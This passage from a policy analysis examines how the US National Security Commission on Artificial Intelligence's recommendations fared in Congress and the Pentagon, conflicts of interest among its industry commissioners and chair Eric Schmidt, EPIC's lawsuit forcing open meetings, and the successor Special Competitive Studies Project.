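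Defense One (2021) reported that the commissioners saw congressional interest in the academy. But neither proposal appears in Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. The act took smaller steps. It told the government's personnel office to create or update job categories for software and data specialists, which makes them easier to recruit. It also formally established a Naval Community College whose subjects include AI, but it serves the Navy and Marine Corps, while the commission's academy was for civilians.

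The commission also recommended granting permanent residence to foreign students who earn science and technology doctorates at American universities. The House passed a version of this proposal in February 2022, but Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act.

The commission also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, which would have cost $2 million a year. Stanford HAI's list for fiscal 2022 does not include the council either, and the White House still does at least some of this work through the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976. Michael Kratsios, who announced the Genesis Mission money, runs that office. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a $2 million council or a $16 million corps. A new council takes authority from existing offices, and a new academy needs a lasting commitment from people who may be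 out of office when its first students graduate.

The commission proposed a steering committee to coordinate emerging technology at the Defense Department. The department's best-known reform addressed the commission's complaint about scattered responsibility in a different way. In 2022 the department merged its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office of its chief data officer and other digital teams into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which NITRD still listed in May 2026. The commission had evidently planned for the AI centre and the data office to remain separate, since its funding table lists separate funding for each.

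### The published counts

The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. That law predates the final report, so all 19 came from the commission's earlier advice and are not evidence of what the final report achieved. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) gives Congress's policy and budget timetable for that year as one reason to publish advice every quarter, an approach that worked well.

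In 2021 congressional committees approved eleven amendments to the NDAA for fiscal year 2022 based on the commission's work. President Biden signed the act on 27 December 2021. Stanford HAI lists 14 provisions in it on AI and related technologies, but its summary links only one of them, section 247, to the commission by name. Others resemble the commission's proposals. For example, section 1531 required a plan for digital infrastructure with examples of "prototypical" platform environments, and the commission had used almost the same words for its own design. The similar wording is good evidence that the commission influenced section 1531, but it does not show how many of the eleven amendments became law.

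The newsletter *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), citing WIRED, gave a much larger number, reporting that the commission's recommendations had entered "over 190 laws this year alone". That cannot be right if "laws" means acts of Congress. The NDAA that Biden signed at the end of December was the 81st public law of the Congress that had opened in January, and even with the bills the previous Congress finished in its last days, the year's total was below 190. The number may instead refer to introduced bills or to separate provisions within bills.

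Section 247 could have produced a better record. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the secretary of defense to report to the congressional defence committees every year for two years on each of the commission's recommendations to the department, stating whether the department intended to carry it out. If so, the report had to give a plan, a timeline and any extra money or legal authority needed. The secretary also had to explain any judgment that a recommendation was unwise, unworkable or already covered by the department's other work. The section also required yearly briefings on progress and the money spent.

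The rule about separate work is especially useful because it distinguishes recommendations that changed what the department did from those that described what it was already doing. None of the public tallies makes that distinction. But the section did not cover other agencies or require the department to publish the reports, and it expired in December 2023, before the commission's 2025 deadline.

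The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 law as the AI commission, has a fuller public record. It made 82 recommendations on cybersecurity, and its successor organisation scores their implementation every year. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2025) judged that the government had fully implemented about 35 per cent of them, with another 34 per cent close to implementation and 17 per cent on track. The fully implemented share had been 48 per cent a year earlier, so roughly ten recommendations lost that status.

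The scorers have an interest in the result, because they are assessing their own side's proposals and pressing for more action. Even so, the drop shows that a single count is a poor guide to what lasts. A government can close an office, cut its staff or let a programme lapse while the law that created it remains in force. The 2021 tallies of the AI commission's work don't show whether any of those successes were later reversed.

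### The research resource as a test case

Whether the commission's proposal for a National AI Research Resource was adopted depends on the definition of "adopted". The commission wanted to give university researchers and students access to computing power and data that only large companies could afford. It first recommended a task force to design the resource, and Congress created one in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. In the final report, the commission asked Congress to authorise and fund the resource itself, starting at $30 million a year, with private partners contributing more.

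The NAIRR Task Force (2023) started work in June 2021 with 12 members from universities, government and private organisations. It asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). That is more than $430 million a year, about 14 times the commission's starting figure.

NSF launched a pilot in 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private-sector partners, according to NSF. NSF then set up an operations centre to make the pilot a permanent service. Bruch (2026) reports that the centre will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run the system.

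Congress has still not put the resource into law. The House Science Committee Republicans reported that the committee voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would do so. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed that vote, held on 25 June 2026, as the bill's latest action as of September.

The commission's first recommendation, the task force, was adopted in law in 2021. NSF has since carried out the main idea, and researchers are using the resource. It could still be counted as only partly adopted, because NSF is moving from a pilot to a permanent service and Congress has not passed the law that the commission requested to establish the resource.

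The recommendation is best described as partly adopted. The resource exists and people use it, which matters more than its legal form. But a programme without its own law is easier to shrink or cancel, judging by the Solarium scores.

### Was the Defense Department ready by 2025?

The commission named the foundations that the Defense Department was to lay by 2025, but it set no overall test of whether the department had succeeded. Each foundation therefore has to be judged separately, and the results differ.

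Congress made several of the foundations legal requirements in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the act required the department to set objectives for using AI and ways to measure progress, including gaps in skills. The act also called for a plan for shared digital infrastructure and made it easier for defence offices to contract with leading AI companies. These were sensible first steps, but the infrastructure still had to be built before soldiers and analysts could use it.

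The act set a slower timetable for training than the commission had proposed. It gave the department two years to set up courses on emerging technology for senior leaders, and five years to make them compulsory for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives. The second deadline is in December 2026, a year after the commission wanted the department to be ready.

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a more basic problem with the workforce. The department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce, so it could not reliably judge which skills it lacked. It still had two years to fix this before the end of 2025, but it had so far made little headway on one of the commission's main priorities.

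By 2025 the department had a central AI office and legal duties to plan, measure and train. The evidence on its workforce and research spending is much less favourable. Together with the earlier audit and the training timetable, President Trump's June 2026 call for faster adoption suggests that the department had built some of the foundations by 2025 and was still working on others. The call alone does not prove that the department missed the goal, since a president may want more speed from an organisation that is already prepared.

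## Industry influence, open meetings and the Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission asked the government to spend more on an industry that employed several of its members. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore was head of AI at Google Cloud, and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. All four companies sold cloud computing and wanted Pentagon work. While the commission was operating, Microsoft won the Pentagon's $10 billion JEDI cloud contract, which Amazon had also sought. Two other members worked in venture capital. Chris Darby was chief executive of In-Q-Tel, which the CIA backs, and Gilman Louie was a partner in a private firm.

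### What the companies stood to gain

In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the civil liberties group EPIC, Winters (2022) wrote that these companies stood to profit from the commission's advice. The clearest case is computing power, which all four companies sell and which the Defense Department's shared digital infrastructure and the universities' research resource would both need in large amounts. Faster Pentagon buying would help them as suppliers, and more green cards for skilled workers would help them as employers.

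Some of the commissioners' advice went against their interests. According to VentureBeat, they warned that the AI industry's consolidation was stifling competition and worsening the brain drain. They also asked private industry to set up an organisation with $1 billion over five years to address inequality. The chip grants, which had the most success in Congress, were for manufacturers.

The Pentagon's existing market was not very competitive either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that mergers reduced the defence industry from more than 75 firms to five dominant ones, which together receive about a third of the department's annual contract obligations. New suppliers could therefore benefit the public as well as themselves. The companies' likely gains do not show that the advice was wrong, but they were a good reason for an independent check of the spending figures.

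Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, made a broader criticism in an interview with Hendrix for Tech Policy Press. She questioned the assumptions that militarism is the only way to achieve national security and that AI is essential to American power. A commission of technology executives and former defence officials was unlikely to question either assumption, even if no member had owned any shares. Disclosure forms and abstentions cannot fix that, because the problem lies in whom the appointing officials chose.

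### Schmidt's investments

Eric Schmidt's position as chair was more awkward, because he had money in small companies that sold AI to the government. Jonathan Guyer described the best-known example in *The American Prospect*. Schmidt left Google's parent company in June 2019, and a month later his venture capital firm invested in Rebellion Defense, a startup that makes AI for the military. He also joined its board. Rebellion's website linked his photograph to his profile on the Defense Innovation Board, another Pentagon advisory body.

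Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) raised this and other investments in a letter to the defence secretary, drawing on reports by CNBC and Protocol. The Air Force had selected Rebellion for contracts worth up to $950 million, though the company may have received much less, to help build its Advanced Battle Management System, which uses cloud computing and AI to send information to forces in the field. The commission wanted a network that would join the armed services, so Rebellion's work on this system is the closest match between the commission's advice and one of Schmidt's holdings. Another company in his firm's portfolio, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while he chaired the commission.

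Schmidt did disclose investments to government ethics officials. Guyer reported that Schmidt's ethics form was 38 pages long, compared with 7 to 11 for most commissioners. But Winters writes that the government withheld the whole form when EPIC requested it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Schmidt had stepped aside when he should have.

Warren's letter does not show that Schmidt broke the law. The federal rules it describes bar advisers from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, with penalties of up to five years in prison. A recommendation to give Rebellion a contract would clearly count, but one to spend $32 billion a year on AI research probably would not, because it affects a whole industry. A chair with a broad portfolio could therefore help many of his companies without breaking the rule.

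It is also unclear who was responsible for policing conflicts of interest on the commission. Warren asked the Defense Department whether Schmidt had received any ethics waivers or been advised to recuse himself or sell investments. A federal judge had noted in 2019 that the commission was not part of the department, although its first funding came from the department's budget.

Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* alleges that Schmidt pursued personal and business ties with Chinese AI while warning about it in public. The watchdog cites a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019. Someone with money in China has reason to fear a complete break between the US and Chinese economies, so the allegation fits poorly with the theory that he exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit. It does strengthen the case for disclosing his interests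 publicly.

After the commission ended, Responsible Statecraft (2022) criticised *The Atlantic* for publishing an article on military AI by Schmidt and Work without telling readers that both men had investments in the field.

### The case for including industry, and the abstentions

Congress wanted people who understood the technology, and in 2018 many of them worked for these companies. The appointments were also bipartisan, with the chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees choosing 12 of the 15 commissioners. According to NSCAI, Adam Smith, a Democrat, nominated Horvitz, and Greg Walden, a Republican, nominated Jassy. The members were unpaid, although a salary would have mattered little compared with the value of their shares and their employers' contracts.

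Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) asked commissioners about the appearance of bias. Horvitz answered that they had consulted academics and civil society groups. Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that the country needed universities, technology companies, traditional contractors and small businesses. That is a good reason to hear from companies, but a commission can take evidence from executives without making them voting members.

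Horvitz of Microsoft and Moore of Google abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. These were sensible chapters to choose, since chapter 2, *Foundations of Future Defense* in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), concerns what the Defense Department should build and buy, and chapter 11 concerns money and computing for research. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Jassy of Amazon or Catz of Oracle, who had as much reason to abstain because their companies sold the same kind of service.

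An abstention also comes late, after members have had a chance to shape the recommendations. Horvitz said that he had stayed out of developing those on government's relations with the private sector, which is a stronger safeguard than only abstaining from the vote. But the commissioners described their proposals as interlocking, and the general case for spending more on AI appears throughout chapters on which everyone voted. Work told Guyer that members watched for conflicts and kept particular commercial interests out of their discussions. Those precautions would stop a member from promoting a product, but the main worry was that the commission's advice would help the industry as a whole.

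Schmidt himself acknowledged the confusion at a public event in November 2019. Sitting with a Google official and the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, he joked, "I work with and for both of them."

### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission worked in private during its first year, so the public could not judge these conflicts. EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself in September. It wanted the papers that commissioners had received or written, notice of meetings, and access to those meetings. It sued on 27 September 2019. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, according to EPIC's complaint.

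The case depended on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records that a federal agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available. *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020) explained that FOIA applies to past records and FACA to future meetings.

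The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so fell outside FOIA. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 3 December 2019 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to create the commission. The judge found further evidence in the same 2018 law, where Congress had expressly exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FOIA but not the AI commission.

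The government then argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA. In a second ruling, on 1 June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) found that the duties under the two laws were compatible. The government also cited an exception for committees made up only of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden rejected this argument because the commissioners worked intermittently, had other jobs and were temporary, since the commission itself was temporary. He ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

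The commission held its first public meeting seven weeks later. By the end of February 2021 it had released thousands of pages of documents to EPIC in 14 batches. The two sides settled that July, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The records include working-group papers and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. EPIC (2021) said Schmidt's emails showed a close relationship with members of Congress. One outside presentation framed AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States was too slow to adopt AI. Both ideas became central to the final report. Another presentation recommended using AI to screen job applicants and wearable devices to track workers' conversations. According to EPIC (2020), an early 2019 briefing on how to run an advisory commission contained no recommendations about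 transparency or public participation.

These papers show what commissioners heard, which may differ from what they believed, and EPIC chose its examples as a critic. EPIC did not report finding a bargain between a commissioner and a company in the releases, but they could not settle whether one existed because Schmidt's financial disclosure stayed secret.

The lawsuit's main practical effect was in the commission's last year, when the public could watch the commissioners vote and could comment on a draft of the final report before they approved it. But much of the agenda was already in place, because the commissioners had chosen their subjects and published their first interim report before either ruling.

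### From public commission to private project

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on 5 October 2021, four days after the commission closed. *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) described it as a continuation of the commission's work. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) described a broader focus than the commission's, on how AI and other emerging technologies would reshape national security, the economy and society.

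Work, Michèle Flournoy, Nadia Schadlow and Mac Thornberry joined Schmidt on the board. Flournoy and Schadlow were former officials from Democratic and Republican administrations, and Thornberry, a Republican, had led the House Armed Services Committee when Congress created the commission. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive. Michael Gable, Angela Ponmakha and Tara Rigler, also senior officials on NSCAI's *Staff List*, joined the project too, as did much of the commission's other staff.

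SCSP was modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Rockefeller gathered leading thinkers during the Cold War to study the country's main problems and propose a national strategy. In both cases a wealthy man paid for a strategy that he hoped the government would adopt. Kissinger endorsed the new project and compared its period with that of the earlier one.

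SCSP is a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's private foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt was still SCSP's chair and main funder. It is therefore a very different kind of institution from the commission, even though many of the same people work there.

| | The commission | SCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose its leaders | Congressional committee leaders (12 members), the defence secretary (2) and the commerce secretary (1) | Schmidt founded it and chairs its board |
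| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mainly the Schmidt family's foundation |
| Meetings | Open, with public notice, after the 2020 ruling | No general duty to open them |
| Records | Subject to FOIA | Not subject to FOIA |
| Leaders' finances | Disclosed to the government | No equivalent duty |

EPIC's victory in court does not apply to SCSP, which is a private group and has the right to publish advice and keep its meetings closed, as many think tanks do. The commission's former leaders could therefore continue its work and keep their contacts in government without the duties that the court had just enforced.

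### SCSP's proposals and the risks of advanced AI

SCSP organised its work into six panels covering foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology. It said it aimed to prepare the country to win a "techno-economic competition" by 2030. Its first big report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, in September 2022, presented the rest of the decade as a contest between a world of free expression and one of censorship and coercion. The commission had described the rivalry with China in similar terms, but SCSP applied them to more technologies.

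Defence remained central to SCSP's work. In 2023 SCSP and the RAND Corporation ran wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to explore how commercial technology could help the island defend itself. SCSP published *Vision for Competitiveness* in May 2024 and *Offset X Evolved* in September 2025. "Offset" is the Pentagon's term for using better technology to make up for an opponent's advantages, a strategy Work had promoted as deputy defence secretary. SCSP also moved into subjects that got less attention in 2021. In 2025 it recommended a national robotics strategy to the Trump administration, and it held a summit on AI and biotechnology with another congressional commission.

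SCSP seems to have changed its mind about regulation. Winters reported in April 2022 that one of its blog posts had attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". By June 2023 SCSP had published a memo on options for an authority to govern AI. That November it produced a framework with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory for identifying the uses of AI with the greatest consequences. Such a framework concentrates oversight on those uses and leaves the rest alone.

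Former commissioners have gone further in their own names. Schmidt and Jason Matheny, now head of RAND, wrote a report with two colleagues for the Hoover Institution on how to defend against AI weapons while keeping democracies ahead in the most capable systems. In 2025 Schmidt also argued that countries could deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by threatening sabotage. He called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", Gizmodo reported, and warned against a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

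This is a departure from 2021, when the commissioners mainly feared that the United States would move too slowly. Schmidt was now warning that an American rush for the most advanced AI could provoke a conflict, which is close to what the arms-race critics had told the commission. But he was writing in a personal capacity, so his warning does not show that SCSP agrees. Gizmodo suspected a commercial motive here too, since governments that fear powerful AI may buy it from the people who warn them about it.

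SCSP's public events have kept to the older message. Its AI Expo in Washington in June 2025 brought together companies, officials and academics, and Fortune described the worldview presented there as joining AI, business, geopolitics and defence.

### Has SCSP changed policy?

To show that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) has influenced law or policy, someone would need to find a law or order that followed an SCSP proposal, used the proposal's wording or named it, and had no more obvious source. Such evidence exists for the commission in some cases, such as sections 247 and 1531 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022.

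SCSP's record so far consists mostly of access to senior officials. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, spoke at its 2022 summit, as did Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary. According to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called Schmidt a "helpful resource". The summit appearances don't show that SCSP changed the speakers' views, since they may have already agreed with it.

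Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* makes the boldest claim. It uses meeting records, lobbying disclosures and other documents to argue that Schmidt and his associates played a major part in the 2022 law, and that his investments could benefit from it. Even if that is right, Congress had authorised the factory grants nine months before SCSP existed, so SCSP can take little credit for their design and could only have helped to secure the funding.

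SCSP's own effect is hard to separate from the commission's because the two shared people. Warren notes in her letter that the Senate's version of the defence act for fiscal year 2023 included an extra $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. Senators proposed this in July 2022, nine months after the commission closed, when its former leaders were working at SCSP. Those former leaders may have kept attention on the recommendations, but senators credited the commission in their report.

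Schmidt had other ways to influence the government. Winters, citing Politico, writes that Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office. If a proposal that SCSP favours becomes law, the cause could be the group's research, Schmidt's contacts, his philanthropy or the commission's earlier work.
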